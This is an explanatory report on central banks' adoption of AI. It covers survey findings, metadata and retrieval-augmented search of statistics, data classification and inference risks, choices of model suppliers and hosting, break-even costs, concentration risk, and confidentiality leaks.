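The Cambridge survey found that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of authorities, which supports the view of Agustín Carstens, the former head of the BIS, that central banks are lagging behind. According to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns*, the survey also found that authorities lack data on emerging harms from AI, which raises doubts about their ability to deal with the risks of powerful models.

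The gap between central banks and private firms is smaller if one counts only the use of generative AI. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reports on a Bank of Japan survey whose headline figure is close to the 88% that central banks reported two years earlier. Most of the Japanese firms also considered the technology usable but in need of improvement in all areas. Central banks seem to have adopted chatbots about as readily as private firms, but to have been slower to make AI part of their regular work.

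Many did so deliberately. OMFIF reports that AI "is not allowed near decisions" with financial, reputational or political consequences. A participant quoted in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* said, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people." In OMFIF's *Global Public Investor 2025* survey, 61% of central banks said AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way. The survey also asked about currencies and digital assets, so "operations" may mainly mean investing reserves.

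NDTV reported that the institutions that have gone furthest with AI are the most cautious about its risks. This suggests that their caution is not just unfamiliarity, although the finding rests on few institutions. Their main fear is that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises". If many investment firms use similar models, the models might all recommend selling the same bonds on the same morning, and the price could collapse before anyone can step in. A central bank does not reduce this danger by avoiding AI itself, because the danger comes from AI in the markets. If anything, the danger is a reason for central banks to learn how such models behave.

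The harm from delay therefore depends on the job. A central bank typically sets interest rates about eight times a year, so automating the decision would save almost no labour, and a mistake could do serious economic damage, which leaves little reason to hurry. Supervision is more urgent because banks already use AI to lend and manage risk, and the examiners who oversee them need experience of it now. If the rapid growth that Central Banking found among supervisors is even roughly right, it is happening where the case for speed is strongest.

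## Preparing data for AI

Most of these uses depend on data that a program can find and interpret without help. An economist who has worked with a table for ten years knows that its figures are in thousands and that the method changed in 2019, even if nobody wrote this down, but a language model has only the table and its description. Central banks increasingly treat data as a priority, though not only because of AI. Of the 44 that answered the survey in Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning*, 79.5% named data as a key strategic goal for 2026, while 50% named AI.

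### What makes data AI-ready

In their 2026 bulletin on generative AI, Araujo and colleagues define AI-ready data as data "suitable for consumption by AI systems and models". They list four dimensions: quality, accessibility, compliance with law and ethics, and interoperability, meaning that different systems can exchange the data and interpret them in the same way. The committee surveyed its members again in early 2026, probably for Cova's report. The bulletin's preliminary results from that survey cover guidelines, organisation and risks, but not how many banks have well-documented data. Araujo and colleagues leave open whether central banks' published statistics are machine-readable enough for AI systems to interpret accurately, and they suspect that existing quality frameworks do not properly cover text.

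The first requirement is a written definition of what each figure measures. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists 20 places where a user might look for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries. The possible indicators include the price index for personal consumption and the GDP deflator, which cover different kinds of spending and can give different inflation rates.

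A program must also be able to read the definition. Central banks and statistical offices use a standard called Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange (SDMX), which replaces free-form descriptions with agreed codes. In the data portal of the European Central Bank (ECB), for example, German inflation has the key ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR. ICP is the dataset of consumer price indices, M means monthly, DE means Germany, and N means that the figures have no seasonal or working-day adjustment. The six zeros stand for all goods and services together, 4 for Eurostat as the source, and ANR for the annual rate of change. A footnote in a PDF could contain the same facts, but a program might not connect them to the number.

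Common identifiers do the same job for firms and datasets. If one table has "Müller Maschinenbau GmbH" and another "Mueller Masch.", a shared company number shows that they are the same borrower. The data also need quality checks. Araujo and colleagues imagine one AI agent flagging suspicious values, another estimating missing ones and a third checking the estimates. The metadata would then have to mark every estimate, or a model later trained on the data would treat estimates as figures that banks had reported.

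Version history matters because official figures change after publication. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. A chatbot could repeat a withdrawn statistical series in the same way, so each record needs a release date, a status such as provisional or final, and a link to any replacement.

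Access rights must also stay with the text, because many AI systems copy it into a separate search index, where the original folder's restrictions no longer protect it. Banco de Portugal replaces names with codes (pseudonymisation) and bases access rights on who the user is and what the data are for.

Writing all this down for thousands of old datasets is slow, but language models can help. At the BIS's *13th biennial IFC Conference* (2026), Juraj Botkuljak of the ECB presented a paper on using AI-generated metadata to make financial market data easier to find. A model can draft a readable description from column names and existing manuals, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded. A guess stated as fact in a metadata field may do more harm than a blank, because later users have no reason to question it.

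### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which does not include a central bank's internal files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by searching a chosen collection for passages relevant to the question and giving them to the model to answer from. Araujo and colleagues recommend the method partly because the answer can cite its sources and the bank does not have to retrain the model. Developers can instruct the model to use only the retrieved passages, but it may still fill gaps from its training, so their claim that answers come "exclusively" from the chosen collection is too strong.

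The developers first split the documents into short pieces, called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BIS's *SDMX Chatbot* (2026) describes an assistant that prepares the whole of the SDMX documentation in this way. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector q and compares it with each stored vector d, usually by cosine similarity:

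cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, a question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 with a chunk at (4, 3) and 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 with a chunk at (5, 0), so the first chunk ranks higher. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The ECB has built a prototype that searches data series by their descriptions instead of searching documents. Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, in *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB Data Portal*, follow a question about inflation in Germany and Italy "last year" through the system. One agent rewrites it as "Inflation rate in Germany and Italy in 2024", and another splits it into one query per country. The system first searches the 1,000 most requested series. If a "judge" agent rates the answer as poor, the system searches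 a wider index of about 300,000 series. It then looks up the full metadata of the best matches, puts their keys and the dates into a fixed database query, and fetches the values. Another agent writes the answer, with links to the portal. If the judge agent rates this answer as inadequate, the user gets only the names of possibly relevant datasets, or a message that nothing suitable was found.

Poor data can cause an error at any of these steps.

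| Step | Flaw in the data | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | No agreed list of terms | "Inflation" becomes whichever measure is easiest to find |
| Splitting documents | The unit is in a distant footnote | A chunk has the number without its unit |
| Searching | Two series share one description | Both get the same score, so their order is arbitrary |
| Fetching values | Nothing marks a withdrawn series | The user gets figures that statisticians have replaced |
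| Writing the answer | Passages have no dates | The model mixes an old rule with the current one |
| Judging the answer | The description omits a fact | The judge works from the same description and misses the gap |

In early tests, the ECB prototype was highly accurate at finding the right dataset and series. But the tests concentrated on series in high demand, which probably have the best descriptions, so accuracy could be lower in the rest of the portal. In May 2026, Zlatina Hofmeister, one of the prototype's developers, presented a bot with the same purpose in *Unlocking ECB Statistics with the ECB Data Bot*.

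### A question about inflation

Suppose a country's consumer price index was 120.0 in March 2025, 122.4 in February 2026 and 123.6 in March 2026. Its central bank aims for inflation of 2%. An adviser asks the bank's RAG system what inflation was in March 2026 and expects the change over a year:

123.6 ÷ 120.0 − 1 = 3.0%.

The database also contains the one-month change, 123.6 ÷ 122.4 − 1, or 1.0%, and a seasonally adjusted version of it. Prices in this country usually rise by 0.8% in March, when the winter sales end, so the adjusted figure is about 0.2%. Whoever set up the database named all three series "Consumer price inflation, %" and left the fields for seasonal adjustment and comparison period blank.

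The three descriptions are identical, so their vectors and similarity scores are too. The unadjusted monthly series comes first, perhaps only because it was stored first. The model receives a value of 1.0 for March 2026 and outputs that inflation was 1.0%. The judge agent approves the answer because the country, subject and month are correct. The adviser now believes that inflation is half the target, when it is actually one percentage point above the target. Checking the source would not help much, because the official database does contain that number.

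A more careful colleague might notice that the figure is monthly and convert it to a yearly pace. That gives (123.6 ÷ 122.4)¹² − 1, or about 12.4%, which looks alarming. The adjusted series gives a yearly pace of just over 2%. Seasonal adjustment makes little difference to the annual rate, because that rate compares one March with another, but it is essential for measuring how fast prices are rising now.

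Filling in two fields would have prevented both mistakes. The bank could also set a rule that "inflation" without further detail means the annual rate, or have the system ask the user. According to Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the fourth wave of open data*, gaps in metadata can lead a system to treat the most readily available indicator as inflation.

Chatbots that answer without looking up the data make cruder errors. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose chatbots often gave plausible but wrong values for official statistics. ChatGPT's accuracy was 17% when the researchers made each request in a separate conversation, and 14% when they loaded the latest *World Economic Outlook*, an IMF publication (Conversable Economist, *StatGPT*, 2026). Newer models may well do better, but loading an official publication did not help, perhaps partly because of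 its format. The OECD reports retrieval accuracy of up to 90.7% when the source is well structured.

The IMF's own tool, StatGPT, uses the language model only to turn a request into a formal query to the statistical agency's database. The user receives the exact published figure "every time", as Tebrake and colleagues put it. This prevents invented numbers, but StatGPT could still return 1.0% in the example above. Tebrake and colleagues therefore ask for richer metadata as well as open access to agencies' databases.

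The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how AI models connect to outside data and software. Araujo and colleagues compare it to a USB-C port. India's statistics ministry already offers an MCP connection to its data, so AI assistants can query the official source directly. Connecting internal files through MCP could accidentally expose restricted data, so a central bank has to decide beforehand which data each system may access.

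### Classifying data by sensitivity

Central banks usually make that decision through information classification. They give each document or dataset a class according to the harm that disclosure would do, and the class determines which systems may process it. Araujo and colleagues name renewed classification rules as one of the ways in which central banks manage the risks of AI. The names and number of classes vary, but a typical scheme might look like this:

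| Class | Example | Systems that may process it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Published statistics and speeches | Any approved chatbot |
| Internal | Draft procedures | A chatbot whose supplier may not keep the text or train on it |
| Confidential | Loan records, examiners' files | A model on machines the bank controls, open to named staff |
| Strictly confidential | An interest rate decision before its announcement | None, or an isolated system |

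When a system combines material from several confidentiality classes, the result usually takes the highest class. A summary of ten public reports and one examiner's file is therefore confidential. The search index needs the same treatment because it contains the text of the documents or vectors made from it. The ECB prototype creates its vectors with an embedding model from OpenAI, which is fine for descriptions of public data. If a bank copied that design for examiners' files and used the supplier's own service, it would send every file outside the bank while building the index.

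A document's classification can also change over time. An interest rate decision is among a central bank's most sensitive secrets until it is announced, so its label needs a machine-readable expiry date. Staff may also classify too cautiously. If they mark every document confidential to be safe, the approved chatbot becomes almost useless, and some employees will be tempted to use an unapproved one. Language models can help by flagging confidential passages, but wrongly marking a passage as public does far more harm than wrongly marking it as confidential.

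Another option is to use less sensitive synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. The Bank of Canada trained AI agents on a synthetic version of its payment data instead of the real payments. The Central Bank of Türkiye and Istanbul Technical University found that the quality of synthetic data varies. The Central Bank of Malaysia gives synthetic data a single weighted score based on their statistical distance from the original, their structure, their performance in machine learning tasks and the risk of disclosure. The weakness of a single score is that an exact copy of the confidential data would do perfectly on everything except disclosure risk. A minimum standard for that risk would be safer.

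### The inference problem

Classifying datasets one at a time misses what someone can learn by combining them. Suppose one table shows that the five firms in an industry owe banks €100 million, and another shows that the four domestically owned ones owe €80 million. Subtracting one figure from the other reveals that the foreign-owned firm owes €20 million, which neither table states. Statisticians have long checked their publications for such cases, but AI makes the problem worse because a program can try thousands of combinations, including links between tables and text.

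Removing names from data protects privacy only weakly. Suppose a payment file covers 10,000 people and uses codes instead of names. If one person in 50 has a given employer, one in 50 was born in a given year, one in four lives in a given district, and these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 10,000 ÷ (50 × 50 × 4), or one. Anyone who knows these facts about a neighbour can probably find the neighbour's payments.

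The World Bank's *From data to inference* gives the example of AnaCredit, the ECB's dataset of loans to companies and other legal entities. The dataset leaves out loans to individuals, but in 2025 the ECB acknowledged that a person could be identifiable if an entity's record included an address and the entity's name contained the person's name. Payment systems hold much more detail. Brazil's central bank operates Pix, a fast payment system, and can see every transaction on it.

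Some inferences are also predictions. If a company pays its suppliers late, has used up its overdraft and stopped hiring, a model may predict that it is about to fail. A supervisor would want to know this, but the prediction could be wrong, and it could seriously damage the company if its creditors learned of it. The World Bank is particularly concerned about people in developing economies who face extra scrutiny because AI wrongly flagged them and who cannot afford to challenge the flag. It found that central banks' public data protection policies and AI strategies do not clearly explain the rules for such inferences, and cites the South African Reserve Bank and the Bank of England as examples.

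The World Bank recommends maintaining a list of AI tools that records whether each one makes inferences about people, having humans review the results, and keeping datasets separate unless there is a clear rule for combining them. The last recommendation conflicts with part of the case for AI-ready data, because the common identifiers that help a central bank trace a borrower across its records make unwanted links just as easy. Complete separation would prevent useful work, such as detecting money laundering across several banks. A sensible compromise is to approve each link for a stated purpose and reclassify the combined data.

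Some techniques allow analysis without pooling the records. The Bank of Italy has developed a way to run linear regressions on data from institutions that hold different information about the same people. To estimate the coefficients

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

a researcher needs only sums of products, such as income times debt added up over everyone. The institutions can compute these sums on protected data, so that none of them sees another's records. They still have to match the people in their files, and the method controls only how they calculate the result. Whether the result itself gives away too much about a small group is a separate question.

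### Collecting data or buying them

Central banks collect much of their data themselves but also buy some from private companies. The BIS's 2025 report to the G20, quoted in ABA Banking Journal, described a trade-off between "collecting and providing in-house data versus purchasing them from external providers". The BIS expects AI to make central banks rethink their roles as compilers, users and providers of data.

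A central bank that collects its own data can often require every lender to report under the same definitions. It knows how the figures were produced and can usually decide which systems may process them. However, collection burdens the reporting firms, and designing a new return can take years. Purchased data arrive sooner and cover things that no bank reports. For example, the BIS Innovation Hub's Project Neo estimates the current state of the Swiss economy from sources such as retail sales, rail transport and health insurance, which are available earlier than official statistics.

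When a central bank buys a dataset, the licence may allow its economists to read it but not to put it into a language model, keep a model trained on it after the contract ends, or share the results with another central bank. The seller may also keep its methods secret. For example, if a job advertising site gains customers, its number of vacancies rises even when the labour market is unchanged, and a buyer who does not know about the new customers will misread the increase. It therefore makes sense for a central bank to collect the data it uses for its main decisions and published statistics itself, and to buy data for early signals that it can later check against its own.

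### Sharing standards and tools

The Irving Fisher Committee, like the BIS in 2024, wants central banks to do much of this preparation together, in large part to reduce costs. If each of the committee's 110 members had its own format, they would need a translation for every pair of members, or 110 × 109 ÷ 2 = 5,995 in all. With a common standard such as SDMX, they would need only 110, one for each member. Software that reads the standard also works for everyone, and the BIS-led initiative sdmx.io offers such tools.

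Poorer countries stand to gain most from shared tools. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said in April 2026 that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to embed AI, Reuters reported. A small central bank can use free software that it could not have afforded to develop, such as the World Bank's metadata editor. The BIS Innovation Hub runs the Ellipse Data and Knowledge Platform, a community in which central banks and regulators share source code and jointly develop AI tools for supervision. Free tools reduce the shortage of skills but don't end it, because each bank still needs someone to install and maintain the software and describe the local data.

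Sharing the data themselves is harder. Secrecy laws often prevent a central bank from sending loan records abroad, and a model trained on those records may retain some of their contents. Sharing tools also carries a risk, since an error in a widely used program would affect many countries' figures at once.

Statistics with the same code can measure different things. The main US consumer price index includes an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, while the EU's harmonised index leaves this cost out. If both had the code for "all items", an AI system could compare the two inflation rates without any warning of this difference. International standards help most when they also record such national differences, which only the statisticians in each country know well enough to document.

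## Choosing models, computing power and suppliers

Once its data are in order, a central bank has to choose a model to process them and computers to run it on, and one choice limits the other. The developers of the strongest models keep the parameters secret and sell access, so a bank can use these "closed" models only on the developer's computers or a cloud company's. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a bank can run one on its own computers.

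### Which suppliers central banks use

OpenAI's models are the most popular among central banks, according to the BIS survey that probably underlies Cova's report. Cova's abstract does not cover suppliers, and the summary in Central Banking includes no percentages, so "most popular" could mean that nine in ten central banks use OpenAI's models, or that three in ten do and fewer use any other supplier's.

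The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has more detailed figures, from late 2025 and January 2026. Respondents could name several suppliers.

| Supplier of the model | Central banks and regulators | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% | 76% |
| Microsoft | 26% | 18% |
| Google | 22% | 57% |
| Meta | 17% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 35% |
| DeepSeek | 9% | 15% |
| No model | 24% | 5% |

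The survey's best-known figure, that 69% use OpenAI, covers all 615 organisations that answered the question, not just the authorities. Reuters wrote that these respondents "rely on" OpenAI. That is too strong, because an organisation that uses OpenAI for one minor task counts the same as one that could not work without it.

Microsoft's second place among the authorities is odd because the survey's label for it was "Phi", a family of small open-weight models that few people outside technical teams have heard of. Some officials who chose it were probably thinking of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, which at the time ran mainly on OpenAI's models. If all 34 authorities that chose Microsoft meant Copilot, and none of them had also chosen OpenAI, the number using OpenAI's models would rise from 62 out of 130 (48%) to 96 (74%), so the true share is somewhere between the two.

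The authorities are far behind financial firms in using Google and Anthropic but only three percentage points behind in using Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight. This fits a preference for models that an institution can run itself. The figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, are harder to interpret because they don't separate institutions that downloaded the model from those that send their text to DeepSeek's own service.

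OpenAI's lead has narrowed among the largest commercial banks. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* cites data from Evident, a company that tracks banks' use of AI. OpenAI's share of the uses that banks disclosed fell from about half to about a third in the roughly eighteen months to the end of 2025. This is compatible with the 76% in the table, because a bank counts as an OpenAI user even if only one of its three projects uses OpenAI.

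In the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, 63% of central banks used both open-source and closed models, 14% used only closed ones, 14% only open-source ones and 9% neither. The banks chose open-source models mainly for their low cost and to depend less on suppliers. But open-source models included BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, so a bank counted as using them might only sort sentences with BERT, which is much easier than running a modern chatbot on its own servers.

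### Three ways to run a model

The simplest arrangement is to use the supplier's model over the internet. An employee's question and any attached document travel over an encrypted connection to the supplier's data centre. The supplier's computers decrypt them, because a model can't normally work on encrypted text, and send back the answer. The contract determines how long the supplier may keep the text and whether it may train models on it. The central bank needs no special hardware and can use new models as soon as they come out.

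In a private cloud, a cloud company sets aside computing capacity for the central bank and runs the same closed model there. The model's developer need not see the text, and the bank can usually choose the country where the servers are and hold the keys to its stored files. A "private" cloud can be anything from dedicated machines to a walled-off account on shared ones, so the bank has to check what it is buying. US law also lets the authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad. Araujo and colleagues discuss such problems under the heading of data sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data.

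The third arrangement is to run an open-weight model on-premises, on the central bank's own computers. The bank downloads the parameters, loads them onto its servers and can then disconnect the system from the internet. The size of the model determines what hardware the bank needs. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text, which is too much for a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A small model with 4 billion parameters needs only 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a good desktop computer.

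| | Supplier's service | Closed model in a private cloud | Open-weight model on-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The strongest models on sale | Usually the same models, sometimes later | Some months behind the strongest |
| Confidentiality | The supplier processes the text | The cloud company's machines process it | The text need not leave the building |
| Cost | A price for each use | A price for each use or a fee for reserved capacity | Mostly fixed |
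| Upkeep | The supplier's job | Shared with the cloud company | The bank's own staff |
| Dependence on a foreign supplier | The supplier can end the service | The developer or the cloud company can end it | New chips and models come from abroad, but the installed system keeps working |

A bank can also rent machines from a cloud company and install an open-weight model on them itself. It then still depends on the cloud company but no longer on the model's developer.

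How much the gap in capability matters depends on the task. Many models can find a clause in a contract, so being some months behind makes little difference. The gap matters more for an agent that works through many steps, because small differences in reliability accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error in about 61% of attempts. At 97% per step, the figure drops to 22%.

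Araujo and colleagues report that in late 2024, 35% of central banks used cloud services in their regular business, 39% were only testing them and 26% did not allow them. More than 40% preferred on-premises systems for AI. Central Banking's *Fintech benchmarks* of 2025 put the share using some form of cloud at about 80%, most commonly to run software and store data. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that more central banks had moved to the cloud since 2024, because a bank that stores its email there would count among the 80% even if it bans cloud-based AI.

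The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found much lower cloud use, with 46% of authorities reporting none. Some of them probably use a chatbot through its supplier's website and don't think of it as a cloud service. The centre's summary also understates the use of Microsoft's Azure. It gives a figure of 39% "among regulators who do use cloud", but that is 48 of all 123 authorities that answered. Excluding the 56 that use no cloud, the figure is 48 of 67, or 72%.

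For most central banks, the sensible choice is a mix of systems matched to how their data is classified, with a private cloud for much of the material that is neither public nor confidential. The drawback is that staff have to maintain two or three systems and remember which one to use.

### When owning the hardware pays

Suppliers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A bank with its own hardware pays a fixed amount each month for the machines, whether or not anyone uses them, and a small running cost per token, mostly for electricity. Owning becomes cheaper above the break-even volume

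V = F ÷ (p − c),

where F is the fixed monthly cost, p the supplier's price per million tokens and c the bank's own running cost per million tokens. Take a fixed cost of $30,000, a supplier's price of $5 and a running cost of $1. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative rather than current prices. The break-even volume is 30,000 ÷ 4 = 7,500 million tokens, or 7.5 billion a month.

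The $5 is an average, because suppliers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. If reading costs $3 per million tokens and writing $15, and the model reads five tokens for each one it writes, the average is (5 × 3 + 15) ÷ 6 = $5. A bank whose model mostly reads long files would pay less per token and need a higher volume to break even.

In a central bank with 2,000 employees and 21 working days a month, 7.5 billion tokens a month is about 179,000 tokens per employee per day, or some 134,000 words. That is the length of a long novel, so ordinary chatbot use will not reach it, but agents could. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of files at each of 100 steps uses 5 million tokens on one task, so 1,500 such tasks a month would use 7.5 billion.

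The machines also have to handle the load. Spread evenly over a 30-day month, 7.5 billion tokens come to about 2,900 per second. If all the work arrives during eight-hour working days, the rate is about 12,400 per second. A system that costs $30,000 a month but can process only 5 billion tokens in that time will never break even at these prices. A bank can improve its chances of breaking even by running large jobs, such as summarising an archive, overnight.

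The break-even volume depends heavily on the assumptions. If the bank has to spend another $20,000 a month on specialists to run the system, the volume rises to 12.5 billion tokens. If the supplier's price falls to $2, it rises to 30 billion, and at $1 or less owning the system never saves money. Araujo and colleagues expected the cost of AI to fall over time, which makes it risky to buy hardware based on today's prices. They also noted that running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so few central banks have reason to train a large model from scratch.

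Saving money is seldom the best reason to own the hardware. At 1 billion tokens a month, the bank in the example would pay $31,000 a month for its own system and $5,000 for the supplier's service. It would therefore pay an extra $26,000 a month, or $13 for each of its 2,000 employees, to keep its text on its own premises. That is worth paying if the system allows staff to use AI on loan records and examiners' files, but not if they only use it to translate press releases.

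Central banks seem less worried about money than about obtaining equipment and staff. A small central bank may be able to afford a server but have nobody who can keep it running. In the 2024 survey, central banks ranked IT costs last among ten risks of AI. By contrast, 45% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey named technology and infrastructure as an obstacle, compared with 28% of financial firms. The SEACEN Centre also lists IT infrastructure as a persistent challenge.

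### What happens when a supplier fails

Concentration risk arises when many institutions depend on the same few suppliers. A problem at one supplier is then harder for each institution to handle, because the others run into difficulty at the same time and look for the same alternatives.

An outage is the mildest case. A service that works 99.5% of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. Economists who use it to summarise research can wait, but a payments department that relies on it to sort fraud alerts may face a backlog within hours. If commercial banks use the same supplier, their systems that depend on it stop at the same time, and supervisors lose a tool just when they need to find out what is happening.

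A price rise does more harm if the bank can't easily change supplier. Suppose a bank pays $10,000 a month for 2 billion tokens, at $5 per million. If the supplier doubles its price, the bank pays another $10,000 a month. Moving to a competitor that still charges $5 would mean rewriting instructions and retesting every application, at a cost of, say, $240,000. The bank would need two years to recover that cost, so it may well stay. Economists call this lock-in, and it grows with every application a bank builds around one supplier's product.

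Withdrawal can be the most disruptive, since the central bank cannot pay to restore the service. Suppliers regularly retire old versions of their models, which is a particular problem for statistics. For example, a central bank might use a model to score every speech since 2000 for how strongly it hints at higher interest rates. If the supplier replaces the model and the new one scores the same speeches a little higher, the index jumps although nobody has changed their tone. The statisticians then have to rescore 26 years of speeches. With an open-weight model, they could have kept the old version for as long as they liked. A supplier might also leave a country, or its home government might forbid it to serve foreign public institutions.

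Shared mistakes are a less visible danger. If a lender uses a model to check its loan contracts and the model misreads a clause, a supervisor who screens the contracts with the same model is likely to make the same mistake. Using a different model would give the supervisor a better chance of catching the error, though it would not always work.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 43% of authorities were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of financial firms. Yet few of the authorities collected data on which outside AI suppliers their supervised firms depend on, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years. Most could not say how many banks would be in difficulty if OpenAI's service stopped. In the 2024 survey, central banks ranked dependence on suppliers sixth of the ten risks, well behind privacy and cyber security.

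In a contribution to the Cambridge report, three BIS economists divide the AI supply chain into five layers: chips and other hardware, cloud services, training data, models, and the applications people use. Some companies operate in all five. The economists write that five providers account for more than 80% of the models that respondents use. The share appears lower in the survey's own chart, where the five most popular named suppliers received 1,162 of 1,697 mentions, or 68%. Either way, the market is concentrated, and the layers make the problem worse because a bank's two carefully chosen models may both run in the same cloud.

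### Reducing the dependence

Using several suppliers protects against outages much better if they use different data centres. A service that fails 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Two such services that fail independently are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if both run in one cloud that fails 0.2% of the time, that cloud's failures alone will stop them together for 17.5 hours a year.

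Large commercial banks are already turning to "a broader range of providers", Alexandra Mousavizadeh, the head of Evident, told Digital Journal. Evident connects the shift with Anthropic's reputation for coding and Google's existing cloud customers, so performance and convenience may explain it better than fear of dependence. A bank that adds Google's model because it already uses Google's cloud has a wider range of models but relies more on Google.

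A second supplier also costs money, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so staff have to test both models. Araujo and colleagues recommend a modular design, in which the bank can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Applications would send their requests to an internal program that passes them to whichever model the bank has chosen. This makes switching models easy, but someone still has to check the new model's answers.

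To prepare for that work, an exit plan should list every application that uses the supplier, how long the bank can manage without each one, and what would replace it. The bank also needs its own copies of the instructions, the search index and a set of test questions with known answers. The contract should require enough notice for the bank to test a replacement. If testing takes four months and the supplier has to give only three months' notice, the bank faces a month without the service. The only convincing way to check the plan is to switch a real application to its replacement for a day. For many office tasks, an open-weight model on a modest server would be an adequate fallback, even if staff normally prefer a stronger model.

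Smaller specialised models can take over some of the work permanently. BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) describes small language models as cheaper versions of LLMs for particular tasks. They suit narrow, repetitive jobs with answers that staff can check, such as assigning industry codes to company descriptions. A small model could handle the 90% of descriptions that are straightforward and pass the rest to a larger one, except for confidential cases, which would have to go to a person or an on-premises model. An outage at the larger model's supplier would then delay at most a tenth of the work.

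There is little evidence on specialised models. In October 2024 the BIS published a study of language models trained on central bank texts. Central Banking reported that the models could analyse sentences but needed more work on complex content. General models have improved greatly since then, so a central bank should test an ordinary open-weight model before it pays to train its own. A few central banks use in-house models. One high-income central bank in the Asia-Pacific region told Central Banking that its risk department uses an "in-house AI model", which could mean anything from a model it trained itself to a downloaded one behind an internal website.

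Central banks could go beyond the exchange of tools and experience that the BIS proposed in 2024 and share infrastructure. They could jointly run a data centre or rent what Araujo and colleagues call a community cloud, which is reserved for a particular group of organisations. If ten central banks split the $30,000 monthly cost of the system in the earlier example, each would pay $3,000 a month and break even at 750 million tokens instead of 7.5 billion. They could also share engineers, who may be harder to find than funding.

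A shared system would most benefit countries too small to run their own, but they would also have the least influence over it. Nine of the ten central banks would send their text abroad, though to a public institution rather than a company, and secrecy laws might forbid sending the very records that justify an on-premises system. The members would have to agree whose work comes first when a financial crisis makes them all busy at once. A fault in the data centre would cut off all ten banks, so the group would need a second site, which would raise the cost per member again.

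## Security, confidentiality and wrong answers

Whichever model and supplier a central bank chooses, it has to decide how far to trust the system with confidential information and figures. Central Banking's summary of the new BIS survey mentions cyber security and privacy as continuing concerns but doesn't rank the risks, and Cova's abstract doesn't discuss risks. Two other surveys provide detailed rankings.

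### How central banks rank the risks

Araujo and colleagues asked central banks in late 2024 to rate ten risks. For its Risk Management Benchmarks 2026, Central Banking put a similar question to risk departments and reported the results in *Privacy and security seen as top AI risk*. These are the top four in each survey:

| Rank | Araujo and colleagues, late 2024 | Central Banking, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
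| 1 | Privacy | Privacy and security |
| 2 | Cyber security | Deepfakes of senior officials |
| 3 | Bias | Communication, such as the spread of misinformation |
| 4 | Explainability | Damage to reputation from AI mistakes |

Privacy and security rank first in both surveys, but that was almost inevitable in 2026 because the newer survey merged the top two risks from 2024. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people, were not among the ten options in 2024, so their second place in 2026 doesn't show that concern has grown. Reputation rose from ninth to fourth, but the newer wording specifies mistakes caused by AI, which are easier to picture than a general loss of reputation. The surveys also had different respondents. Statisticians, who were well represented in 2024, deal with bias every day, while risk managers deal with fraud and bad publicity.

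Unsure answers lowered a risk's score, as they did with the 2024 survey's scores for expected benefits. A new and poorly understood risk could therefore rank low because few people felt able to judge it.

Most risk managers in the 2026 survey worried less about financial losses from AI. Central Banking reported that opinions varied widely on some risks and that central banks in the Americas were the most concerned about deepfakes. Both surveys measured worry, which may not match how often problems occur.

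### How confidential text gets out

The simplest leak happens when an employee enters confidential text into an outside service. Someone who asks a public chatbot to draft a statement on the merger of two named banks has disclosed the merger, even without uploading a file. The supplier may keep the text in its records, where a hacker, a careless employee or a court order could expose it.

Training staff helps, but a large institution can't rely on it alone. Suppose each of 2,000 employees has a one-in-1,000 chance of making this mistake in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that month is

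1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 86%.

If training halves each person's chance, the figure is still 63%.

Most central banks therefore restrict the tools themselves. In the 2024 survey, 75% had restrictions on AI tools, 12% were working on them and 13% had none. Some used web filters to block outside services, and others banned AI tools in restricted areas. Many allowed confidential material only in separate, secure systems, often with no internet connection. A web filter can block only the addresses on its list, so it may miss an AI feature added in an update to software the bank already uses, such as automatic transcripts in a meeting program. The country where data are stored also matters. *Integrating non-traditional data and AI into central banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists control over this, known as data residency, among the things the Bank of Canada has to weigh in its use of AI.

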